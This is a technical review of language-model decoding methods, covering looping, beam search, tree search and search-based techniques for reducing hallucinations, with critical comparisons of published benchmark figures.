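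Newer models still loop when decoding involves little randomness. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found loops in every reasoning model it tested at low temperature. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and harder mathematics problems usually increased looping. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. Random sampling does not fully prevent loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs from models given no particular topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor, though it describes such cases as uncommon. None of these three studies tested wider beams.

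### Beam search and factual accuracy

Since beam search favours probable text, it might also favour true statements. Shi and colleagues tested this on FActScore biographies with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Beam search had the highest factual precision of 14 decoding methods:

| Method | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 47.8% |
| Eta sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens | 46.8% |
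| Temperature sampling | 45.1% |
| Top-p sampling | 44.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 44.7% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that methods without randomness produce fewer hallucinations. The table only partly supports this, because three kinds of sampling did at least as well as greedy decoding, which has no randomness. They also chose each method's best setting after seeing its scores, which can create small differences by chance, and they did not adjust for length. Zhao and colleagues found that longer biographies tend to be less precise, so if beam search produced shorter ones, that could account for part of its three-point lead over greedy decoding.

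Beam search shortened answers in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024). Pythia 12B, a 2023 model, answered ambiguous factual questions using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. A second model then judged whether each sentence was supported by those passages or by similar documents from Pythia's training data. When no support was required, beam search gave fewer correct answers than top-p sampling. As Stolfo gradually raised the share of sentences that needed support for an answer to count, the scores for sampling and greedy decoding dropped quickly, while those for beam search hardly changed, particularly with a beam width of 10.

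Much of this came from copying. Wider beams produced shorter answers in which a larger proportion of the text matched the retrieved passages word for word. That may suit someone who needs a source for every sentence, but it is less useful for a long report that has to combine several sources. The result is also weak evidence about how wider beams affect answers that have no source to copy from.

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) likewise found that beam search produced summaries more faithful to the source than greedy decoding or top-p sampling did, on nearly every measure. Scores kept rising with wider beams, but only because the researchers picked the summary from each beam that scored best on that same measure. Wide beams therefore contain more faithful summaries, but this result doesn't show that the model's own probabilities can identify them.

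*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on whether newer models' more probable answers are also more accurate. It tests eight decoding methods, including beam search with widths of 1 to 3, on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. The six benchmarks cover mathematics, science, medicine, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, with outputs of up to 3,072 tokens. Changing a method's settings to favour more probable outputs nearly always made the outputs more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

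Across the different questions in a benchmark, answers with a higher probability were usually correct more often. This could be because easy questions make a model both confident and right. But among several answers to the same question, which is the comparison beam search relies on, the connection between probability and correctness was weak and inconsistent. For base models, more probable answers even followed instructions less well.

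These experiments don't measure factual precision in long prose, and their beam width of 3 is narrow. The precision figures for beam search come from 2023 models, whose error rates were many times higher than those of current models. Shi and colleagues also found that decoding method mattered less for larger models and for instruction-tuned models, so the small advantage in their test has probably shrunk.

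Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes it as still suitable for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarisation, but less suitable for dialogue or stories.

### Using the beam to estimate uncertainty

The candidates that beam search discards at the end can still show how sure a model is. Detectors such as semantic entropy use random samples instead, which wastes effort on short answers because the same answer comes up repeatedly. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Gemma 3 4B gave ten sampled answers of two to four tokens to a trivia question, 30 to 50% were duplicates, whereas beam search always returns ten different answers.

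Treating these ten as equally likely would give the rare ones too much influence, so Fadeeva and colleagues weight each candidate bᵢ by its share of the beam's total probability:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

The uncertainty of an answer y is then

U(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y))

where s is a score from 0 to 1 for how close two answers are in meaning. Suppose the answer is "Canberra" and the beam contains "Canberra" (0.60), "the city of Canberra" (0.15) and "Sydney" (0.05). If s is 1 for the first two and 0 for "Sydney", the uncertainty is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%.

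The estimate ignores every answer outside the beam, so it works best when the beam holds most of the probability. According to a theorem in the paper, ten beam candidates always give a smaller expected error than ten random samples if the candidates hold more than 84% of the probability. That threshold is too low, because the proof uses the largest possible variance of the samples where it should use the smallest. If the beam holds 85% and every answer outside it has a completely different meaning, the squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225 for the beam but 0.85 × 0.15/10 = 0.0128 for sampling. A threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, holds in every case. The beam held more than 84% of the probability on only 22.7% of the trivia questions.

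The method still worked in practice. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on six question-answering datasets with six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They measured how well the uncertainty scores identified bad answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing random samples with beam candidates raised this measure from 0.379 to 0.417 for the instruction-trained Llama model and from 0.630 to 0.650 for the base version of Gemma, but by only 0.001 for the base version of Qwen3.

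All of these answers were limited to 10 or 20 tokens. In the two datasets that Fadeeva and colleagues broke down by length, beam search's advantage over sampling was already negligible at about seven tokens. At that length, random samples repeat each other less, and the candidates in the beam account for less of the total probability. For an answer of several hundred tokens, ten candidates would account for almost none of that probability, and they might differ only in a comma or a synonym.

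Beam search can still help check a long answer one fact at a time. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes a detector that has a model regenerate key facts from an answer and looks for inconsistencies. On question-answering datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the detector worked better in most settings when the facts were regenerated by beam search with a width of 5 than by greedy decoding, but beam search required more computation.

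## How tree search estimates where a partial answer will lead

Beam search ranks partial answers only by the text they already contain, so it can drop an opening that would have led to the best answer. Tree search adds an estimate of the unwritten part. This estimate can come from a few tokens of lookahead, from statistics about the model's usual confidence, from completing the answer several times, or from a value function, which predicts the final score.

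### Best-first search and A*

All the answers a model could give to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each node below it is a partial answer, each branch adds a token, and the leaves are finished answers. To expand a node, the program runs the network on that partial answer and gets the probabilities of the possible next tokens. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that running the network took more than 99% of the time in their tree search, so an efficient search expands few nodes.

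Beam search moves down the tree one level at a time. Best-first search instead keeps a list of every unexpanded partial answer, short or long, and always expands the one with the highest score. In the two-token example from beam search, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and their best second tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. If the score is the joint probability, the program expands the root and then A, which gives a finished answer with probability 0.24. B now has the highest score, 0.4, so the program expands it and finds the mode, with probability 0.36. It can then stop because nothing else on the list has a higher score.

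In longer texts, this score favours short partial answers. Suppose the finished answer will have 100 tokens. One partial answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has 5 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Their joint probabilities are about 0.00001 and 0.03, so the program expands the second one, even though its individual tokens are less probable. It may expand a huge number of short partial answers before it finishes a long one.

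The A* algorithm, which dates from 1968, corrects for this by scoring a node n as

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the joint log probability so far, and h, the heuristic, estimates the log probability of the best continuation. If h assigns a probability of 0.8 to every missing token, the 50-token text scores about ten times as high as the other text, and the program continues with it. In the two-token example, an exact heuristic would score A at 0.24 and B at 0.36, so the program would never expand A.

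Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that A* is certain to find the best answer if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. For text, this means it must never underrate the best continuation. Assuming a probability of 1 for every missing token always meets this condition, but it turns A* into plain best-first search. Assuming 0.8 is more useful but can break the condition, because some continuations will be more probable than that. Nobody has a heuristic for open-ended text that is accurate and always meets the condition, so practical methods give up the guarantee.

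### Looking a few tokens ahead

The most direct way to estimate a continuation is to write some of it. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding*, kept the procedure of beam search but changed the ranking. Before choosing which candidates to keep, their program continues each one by ℓ tokens and adds the log-probability of the continuation, multiplied by a weight λ:

score = log p(text so far) + λ log p(next ℓ tokens | text so far)

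The lookahead can use greedy decoding, a small beam search, or random samples. A "soft" version feeds the network a blend of likely tokens at each step instead of a single one. All performed about equally well, and greedy lookahead was the fastest.

The method can also look ahead for words that the answer must contain. In one example, the required word is "snow". "Summer" is the more probable next word, but "winter" makes "snow" much more likely a few words later, so the program picks "winter". Using a GPT-2 model that had not been trained for the task, human raters gave sentences containing a set of required words an average of 2.70 out of 3, compared with 2.50 for the same method without lookahead. When the model wrote questions from keywords, lookahead raised the share of keywords that appeared from 90.6% to 100%. For short stories with no required words, adding lookahead to beam search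 raised ratings from 2.32 to as much as 2.63.

In the test with required words, quality peaked at a lookahead of about five to seven tokens and fell at longer lookaheads, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating over long distances. Seven tokens are a third of a 21-token sentence but 1.4% of a 500-token answer. That is enough to detect that a phrase is heading towards "snow", but not that an essay is heading towards a topic the model knows little about.

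### Estimating the rest from typical probabilities

Grosse and colleagues avoid writing lookahead text. Their method, Uncertainty-guided Likelihood-Tree Search (ULTS), splits the best joint probability reachable from node i into a known and an unknown part:

vᵢ = cᵢ × Δᵢ

The known part, cᵢ, is the joint probability of the text so far. The unknown part, Δᵢ, is the probability of the best continuation, which the program estimates from how concentrated the model's token probabilities usually are. If one token nearly always gets most of the probability, the most probable partial answer will probably stay ahead, so the program can search greedily. If the probability is usually spread over many tokens, another partial answer is more likely to overtake it, so the program has to explore more.

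Estimating where a partial answer will lead requires a prior, or assumption, about next-token distributions. One version of ULTS draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for generating random sets of probabilities. A number α controls how concentrated those probabilities are. Another version draws from distributions that the model produced on 1,000 training texts. Both versions treat the distribution at each node as independent of the others.

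The program works backwards from the last token. With one token left to write, it draws many next-token distributions from this prior and records the largest probability in each. With two tokens left, it draws a distribution, multiplies each token's probability by a random value from the one-token results, and records the largest product. It continues this way back to the first token. The program does this only once because the results apply to every later search.

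The search then repeats these steps:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child that is most likely to lead to the best answer, until reaching an unexpanded node.
2. Run the network on that node and add its most probable next tokens as children.
3. Multiply each child's joint probability by many random values of Δ, which gives a range of guesses for v.
4. Pass the guesses for the best new child up to the nodes above it.

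Suppose two children, A and B, have joint probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. B leads to the better answer only if its Δ is more than twice A's. If that happens in 25% of the random draws, A has a 75% chance of being best, so the program goes to A. If the tokens after A then turn out to be improbable, the guesses for A fall, and the program may go to B in the next round. The program stops when the estimated chance of beating the best finished answer drops below 10%, or when it reaches a limit on the number of finished answers.

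In a test with GPT-2 on 40-token summaries of Reddit posts, ULTS reached an average log-probability of −18.31 with about 138 node expansions. Beam search with a width of 5 reached −21.33 with 196 expansions, one for the first token and five for each of the other 39. If the logarithms are natural, the summaries from ULTS were typically about 20 times as probable. ULTS may reduce time by less than it reduces expansions, because the program expanded one node at a time, while beam search can run all its candidates through the network together.

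The more probable texts were not necessarily better. In translation, log-probability kept rising with wider searches, but BLEU peaked at a width of about 3, as Koehn and Knowles had found for beam search. ULTS was as repetitive as beam search until Grosse and colleagues added a repetition penalty.

The outputs were only 20 tokens long for Wikipedia articles, 40 for summaries, 60 for news articles and up to 60 for translations. Except in translation, the program ignored the end marker and wrote a fixed number of tokens, which removed the length bias that harms search for the most probable text. The assumption of independence is also harder to defend in a long text. Once a model has started to repeat a phrase, for example, its next tokens may remain almost certain for hundreds of steps, but the prior is the same as for any other text with that many tokens left.

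### Monte Carlo tree search

ULTS and the basic form of lookahead estimate how probable an answer will be. Monte Carlo tree search can use any score for a finished answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, and it learns which branches are promising by trying them. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for computer Go. In the version for language models, each round has four steps:

1. Select: follow the most promising branches from the root until reaching a node with no children.
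2. Expand: have the model write several possible next steps and add them to the tree.
3. Simulate or evaluate: either write the answer to the end and score it, or estimate the score of the partial answer with a value function.
4. Update: add the result to the average score of every node on the path, and increase their visit counts by one.

The selection step has to balance branches that have done well against those that the program has rarely tried. The usual rule, UCT, gives each child the score

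mean + c √(ln N / n)

where the mean is the child's average result, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight of exploration. With c = 1 and N = 10, three candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate | Mean result | Visits | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

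The program tries C next, because one poor result is weak evidence against it. If that attempt scores 0, C's mean drops to 0.1 and its score to 1.20. B then has the highest score, 1.39, so the program tries B. If c were 0.1, the bonus would be too small to outweigh A's higher mean, and the program would have started with A.

UCT does not suit a tree with a branch for every token. An unvisited child has n = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the program would have to try all 50,000 tokens once before it tried any of them twice. Searches with language models therefore often use a variant called PUCT, in which the bonus is

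c × π × √N / (1 + n)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the step. If π is 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C, the scores with c = 1 are 0.92, 0.70 and 0.28, and the program chooses A. The rule saves a lot of work, but it also makes the program slow to try a good step that the model considers improbable.

Length affects how much computation the third step takes. Completing a 2,000-token answer from its first sentence takes nearly 2,000 tokens, so a hundred such simulations take nearly 200,000. A value function needs only one run of a network for each estimate, but it has to be trained first, and its estimates can be wrong.

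The update can also take other forms. Suppose one of ten continuations of a partial program passes all its tests. The average result is 0.1, but the best is 1, and the best matters more when a test can reliably identify the working program. The survey by Wei and colleagues therefore recommends keeping the maximum for code and the average for mathematics, where results are noisier. For questions that depend on retrieved documents, it lists scoring a path by its weakest step. This suits an answer in which every claim should be true, because strong steps cannot make up for a false one.

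### How length sets the depth of the tree

The depth of a search tree is the length of the answer divided by the amount of text each step adds. A 500-token answer gives a tree 500 levels deep if each step is one token, but 25 if each step is a 20-token sentence.

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested both token steps and sentence steps in a system called TS-LLM. Token steps let the program consider the model's most probable next tokens, but they make the tree very deep. Sentence steps keep the tree shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the program considers only a small sample.

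Feng and colleagues trained a value function for each task and compared several ways of using it. In the table below, "best step" means always taking the next step with the highest value. The version of Monte Carlo tree search shown runs several rounds of search before each step, then commits to a step and cannot go back. The last column shows results from generating independent answers with a similar or larger token budget and using a trained reward model to help choose among them. Scores are percentages of correct answers or games won, except for chat replies, where they are ratings from a reward model.

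| Task | Step | Maximum width and depth | Greedy | Best step | Monte Carlo tree search | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Sentence | 6, 8 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Game of 24 | Sentence | 20, 4 | 12.7 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| Logic puzzles | Sentence | 6, 15 | 48.8 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 83.2 |
| Chess endgames | Sentence | 5, 50 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 96.9 | 73.8 |
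| Chat replies | Token | 50, 64 | 0.32 | −1.30 | 2.22 | 1.52 |

Monte Carlo tree search did no better than taking the best step each time in shallow trees, but it did far better in the deepest ones. In school mathematics, generating independent answers worked just as well as tree search. Taking the highest-valued token each time even produced worse chat replies than greedy decoding. Feng and colleagues conclude that deep trees require a search that passes later results back to earlier steps.

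However, a tree 64 tokens deep produces a reply of only about 50 words. The models were also small and old (LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 for chess and chat). Token counts understate the computation that tree search needs, because they leave out running the value function. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that independent answers were more efficient in actual running time.

The limit on how many sentences are sampled at each node can matter as much as the search method. Suppose the model writes the right next sentence 5% of the time. Six samples all miss it 74% of the time, 20 samples 36% of the time, and 50 samples 8% of the time. If every sample misses it, the search cannot recover it, because the program never adds children to a node it has already expanded. In the Game of 24, where a wrong first operation can make the target unreachable, raising the limit from 6 to 50 increased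 the accuracy of best-step search from 43.2% to 74.6%. In school mathematics, raising it from 6 to 10 made no difference.

For longer answers, a step can be a block of fixed size. Wu and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens to search for solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, so the tree was at most 64 blocks deep. They also tried blocks of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. With larger blocks, the program had fewer places to branch and was less likely to find a correct solution. With smaller blocks, it spent much more time reprocessing text it had already written. Like best-first search, their method picks the next node from the whole tree. It also adds a small bonus for depth so that it continues long solutions instead of returning to short ones.

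Wu and colleagues used the search to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks. An earlier attempt to train a much larger model in a similar way had failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the failure to the size of the search space, which grows exponentially with the number of tokens, and to the difficulty of training a value function precise enough to guide every step. Wu and colleagues avoided the second problem by checking finished solutions against known answers instead of training a value function. This isn't possible for a report whose claims nobody has checked in advance.

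In some systems, every node is a complete answer and every branch is a revision of it, so depth doesn't depend on length. A 3,000-word report is at the same depth as a 30-word reply after the same number of revisions, but the program has to write a full draft at every node.

### Branching only where the model is uncertain

Most tokens in a long answer don't need alternatives, because the model is almost certain about them. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's) therefore branches only where two conditions hold. The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, must be in the top 20%, and the most likely token must attend strongly to some earlier token. The second condition is meant to exclude words such as "the", where the uncertainty is only about phrasing. Where both hold, the program follows several of the most probable tokens,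 and elsewhere it samples as usual. Once the tree has 20 branches, the program stops branching and completes them all.

They compared these 20 answers with 20 independent samples from three Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of problems in mathematics and science. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the 20 answers was correct. Entropy-Tree did better in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and problem set, worse in two and equally well in four. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 11 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME with Entropy-Tree and 7 with independent sampling. But the 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 88.4% to 85.6% on MATH-500 with Entropy-Tree. These scores don't measure whether the correct answer can be picked out from the 20.

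Branching at random points gave clearly worse results, so the uncertainty signal does help. Branching later in the answer also lowered the scores, which suits a method that uses up its fixed number of branches early. If the two tests were independent and each let through 20% of tokens, about one token in 25 would be a branching point. With two branches at each, the program would reach its limit of 20 after roughly 125 tokens, and the rest of a 2,000-token answer would come from ordinary sampling. An early choice of approach may well decide whether the model solves a mathematics problem, but a false date on the third page of a report would probably come long after the last branch.

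Another way to use uncertainty is to branch more where the value estimates seem unreliable. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tested this with a separate model that predicts when those estimates are likely to be wrong. The method only matched beam search with instruction-tuned models, and it did worse as it used more computation with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The separate model had worked well on data like its training data, but its predictions were less reliable on the different kind of partial answers that the search produced.

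### Where tree search is worth its cost

The survey by Wei and colleagues recommends lookahead and other heuristics when time is short or partial answers can be scored reliably. It recommends Monte Carlo tree search when only finished answers can be scored reliably, or when promising early steps often don't lead to a good answer.

The benefit of either depends on how well a program can check the result. In mathematics and programming, tree search commonly improves on greedy decoding by 10 to 40%. For open-ended text that can't be verified, the survey reports that tree search is usually only slightly better than a good ordinary decoding method.

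It lists typical depths of 8 to 20 steps for mathematics and 3 to 5 for questions that need retrieved documents. A 1,000-word report split into five equal steps would have 200 words per step, and a single score would have to cover every claim in those 200 words.

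## Tree search against false statements: systems and results

A long factual answer has no known solution or test to check it against, so a search needs another way to score it. Using the model's own confidence would take the least compute. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested confidence as a score by splitting long answers into claims and checking each with Google Search. Signals such as output probability and entropy were not reliably better than guessing at separating true claims from false ones.

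Systems that search for truer text therefore need another way to judge whether it is true. They can use a classifier that reads a supplied source, a model that grades answers, a larger language model, or a series of questions that test how consistently the model repeats a claim.

### What search has to beat

To justify using 50 times the computation of one ordinary answer, a search should do better than other methods that use the same amount. These include generating 50 answers and keeping the one a verifier rates best (best-of-N), choosing the answer that most of the 50 agree on, and letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

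In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared verifier-guided beam search with best-of-N on competition mathematics, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search was clearly better when the model could generate only a few solutions per problem. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, beam search lost its advantage and often did worse than best-of-N. More search helped on hard problems but could worsen results on easy ones. Choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty matched the performance of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

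PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the comparison is still a useful standard that studies of tree search often fail to meet. In their survey, Wei and colleagues call for a standard way to report computation, so that readers can see how much accuracy each method gains for the computation it uses. None of the three tree-search studies below compared search with best-of-N at equal computation, though their figures allow some rough comparisons.

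### Keeping to a source, token by token

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to keep text faithful to a supplied source. Each node in the tree is one token. A classifier estimates whether the text so far agrees with the source, so the program can score a partial answer without finishing it. After 50 rounds of search, the program keeps the token it visited most often, discards the alternatives and starts a new search from there.

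The classifier learns to find the point where an answer first departs from its source. If the sixth word of a ten-word sentence is the first unsupported one, the first five words get the label 1 and the last five get 0. An older method, FUDGE, cuts training texts at random points and gives each piece the label of the whole text. A piece that ends before the error then counts as a hallucination even though it is accurate.

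Choi and colleagues made training examples by pairing answers with the wrong source. They also cut answers short and had a language model finish them at a high temperature, so that the endings would probably contain unsupported statements.

They tested the method on Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. One task was to reply in a conversation using a given piece of knowledge, in at most 32 tokens. The other was to summarise a news article in at most 64 tokens. They also tried a simpler method, KWD, which uses the same classifier to adjust the probabilities of the 50 likeliest next tokens and does no search. An automatic evaluator scored how well the outputs agreed with their sources:

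| Method | Training of the classifier | Replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | No classifier | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Adjusted probabilities (FUDGE) | Random cuts | 83.5 | 90.6 |
| Tree search | Random cuts | 83.9 | 94.3 |
| Adjusted probabilities (KWD) | First error marked | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| Tree search (KCTS) | First error marked | 91.8 | 96.0 |

The better classifier raised the scores with and without search. With that classifier, tree search added about four points to the scores for replies but nothing to those for summaries.

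The methods in the last two rows use fairly similar amounts of computation. For every token, KWD runs the language model once and the classifier 50 times, while KCTS runs each of them 50 times. The classifier is the language model with a small add-on, so KCTS needs roughly twice the computation. It probably takes more than twice as long, because each round of search depends on the one before, whereas KWD can score its 50 tokens together.

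Choi and colleagues did not test best-of-N. Writing 50 complete drafts and classifying each once would have taken about half as much computation as KCTS.

Three human raters, two of them authors of the paper, also judged 100 replies on a three-point scale. Agreement with the source averaged 1.95 for ordinary sampling, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for the version of ChatGPT available at the time. All of these scores measure faithfulness to the supplied passage rather than whether the replies are true.

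### Searching for facts the model already knows

Without a source, the judge has to assess whether a statement is true. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a system called HaluSearch. Each node in the search tree is a sentence. In every round, the model writes ten candidates for the next sentence and completes the answer five times from each. A judging model then grades the completed answers for hallucination on a five-point scale. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if it finds a good enough answer, and the program keeps the path with the best grades.

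The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on three English and three Chinese sets of factual questions. GPT-4 served as the judge, both for the search and for choosing the best of 20 independent answers. The figures for Llama are percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Most consistent of 20 | Best of 20 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 35.6 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
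| TruthfulQA | 24.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| HalluQA | 8.3 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 15.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| ChineseFactEval | 29.6 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 40.8 |

Tree search had the highest score on every set, for both models. Averaged over the six sets, it improved on direct answers by 12.1 points for Llama and 11.5 for Qwen. Best-of-20, a much simpler method, improved on them by 7.9 and 5.7 points, which is about two thirds of tree search's gain for Llama and about half for Qwen.

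With 20 rounds, ten candidates per round and five completions per candidate, the search could also write up to 1,000 complete answers to a question, 50 times as many as best-of-20. Extra attempts help because a judge can pick a correct answer only if the model has written one. If a model gets a question right 3% of the time, 20 attempts include a correct answer 46% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always do. A fair comparison would have used best-of-N with several hundred answers, which the researchers did not test.

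To save time, HaluSearch can switch between "fast" and "slow" generation. A separately trained model determines whether a question needs a search and, during a search, whether the next sentence needs ten candidates or one. On HaluEval-QA, searching every time gave 42.6% correct answers and took 53.3 seconds per question. The setting that searched least gave 37.6% and took 25.4 seconds. That is no better than the 37.8% for best-of-20, although best-of-20 used GPT-4 as its judge and the switching test used a smaller trained model.

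These smaller judges came from the same base models that generated the answers, so Cheng and colleagues call the method self-evaluation. But they trained the judges on grades that GPT-4 gave with access to the correct answers, using questions from HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA. On other questions from those two sets, a judge that wrote a critique before its grade did about as well as GPT-4 or better. On SimpleQA, which supplied no training questions, Qwen scored 12.5% with GPT-4 as the judge, 8.5% with the critique-writing judge, and 6.5% with a judge that gave only a grade, compared with 6.0% for best-of-20. A good part of the gain on SimpleQA therefore seems to depend on the judge's knowledge.

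Each answer counted as either right or wrong. The results show that search can help a model recall a fact, but they do not measure the factual precision of an answer with dozens of claims.

### Asking a larger model about doubtful tokens

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, argue that most tokens need no second attempt and that a few are responsible for most hallucinations. Their program checks the text in blocks of three tokens and searches for alternatives only when a block looks doubtful. The judge, which they call the monitor, is a larger model of the same family. For every token in the block, the program computes

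ratio = probability under the larger model / probability under the smaller model

and accepts the block if the weighted average of the ratios is above a threshold. Suppose the smaller model gives a wrong number a probability of 0.9, the larger model gives it 0.09, and the two models agree on the other two tokens. The ratios are 0.1, 1 and 1, and with equal weights their average is 0.7. The program then rejects the block if the threshold is, say, 0.8. Chakrabarti's experiments with a reference model used the same comparison, as a logarithm and with the two models the other way round.

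To rewrite a rejected block, the program builds a small tree in which each node is a token. It extends every partial block by the smaller model's two most probable tokens and keeps the two extensions with the best ratios. After three tokens, it keeps the best block. This amounts to a narrow beam search ranked by the monitor. The monitor can select only from the smaller model's proposed tokens, so it cannot supply a name that is missing from them.

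The table shows scores with greedy decoding and then with Monitoring Decoding. The monitors had 70 billion parameters for the Llama models and 27 billion for Gemma.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 64.8 → 72.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 54.0 → 64.6 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ-Open) | 36.6 → 40.5 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 23.0 → 31.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 37.9 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 46.1 | 43.6 → 50.2 |
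| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.2 → 27.5 | 81.4 → 85.2 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

Gains on the factual questions ranged from 3.7 to 10.6 points. Gains on mathematics were small for the two Llama models and very large for Gemma. The program rewrote the doubtful tokens, which made up between 10% and 39% of the total, depending on the model and the task.

Monitoring Decoding reports no scores for the larger models on their own. As with Chakrabarti's reference model, the monitor could write the answer itself, and the gains may mostly reflect how much better the larger model is. The method would still be worthwhile if it kept most of the larger model's accuracy with less computation, but the published figures cannot show whether it does.

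Chang and colleagues also compared their method with methods that rely on agreement among drafts. In one, the model writes four answers and picks the one most consistent with the others. This raised TriviaQA scores by only 0.5 to 2.0 points and lowered the mathematics scores of all three models, by up to 11.3 points. It is therefore a weak baseline for mathematics, where a program can instead pick the most common final answer. Chang and colleagues did not test such a majority vote.

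In a speed test with Llama 2, Monitoring Decoding took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and picking the most consistent draft took 12.3 times as long. (The paper also reports a throughput for Monitoring Decoding that implies a factor of only 2.7.) However, the second method used eight drafts in the speed test and only four in the accuracy test. If time is proportional to the number of drafts, four would take about six times as long as greedy decoding, almost the same as Monitoring Decoding. With four drafts, the second method scored 66.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 72.1% for Monitoring Decoding, which had the help of a larger model that the second method did not use.

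### Rejecting sentences without a tree

A program can also check each segment of text as the model writes it, without building a tree. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SHARS, which uses segment-wise resampling. SHARS rejects segments that a detector flags as false and has the model try again. It keeps a single text rather than following several continuations in parallel, and it does not estimate where a continuation will lead.

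The details and figures here come from Paper Notes' summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*. For each new sentence, the program takes these steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims, each attached to the person or thing it is about.
2. Write questions that the claim would answer, and have the model answer each of them several times.
3. Reject the claim if the answers differ too much in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy.
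4. Keep the sentence if every claim passes, discard it if none does, and otherwise rewrite it with only the claims that pass.
5. Stop writing if several sentences in a row fail completely.

The second step prompts the model to give all valid answers to a question. Otherwise, its replies to a question with several correct answers, such as which films an actor appeared in, would vary and make a true claim look like a guess.

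Qwen3-32B wrote FActScore biographies from memory using several methods. One of them, Self-Endorse, checks whether an answer's claims agree with other drafts. Another, SHARS, was run in two settings, one that favours more information and one that favours precision.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
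| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS would raise precision somewhat even if it only refused the hardest prompts. Refusals would help most if greedy decoding's answers to the refused prompts were entirely false. In that case, if all answers had the same number of claims, leaving those answers out would raise greedy decoding's precision to 56% at the first setting's response rate and 63% at the second's. Refusals can therefore explain at most 4 of the 21 points gained in the first setting and 11 of the 26 in the second.

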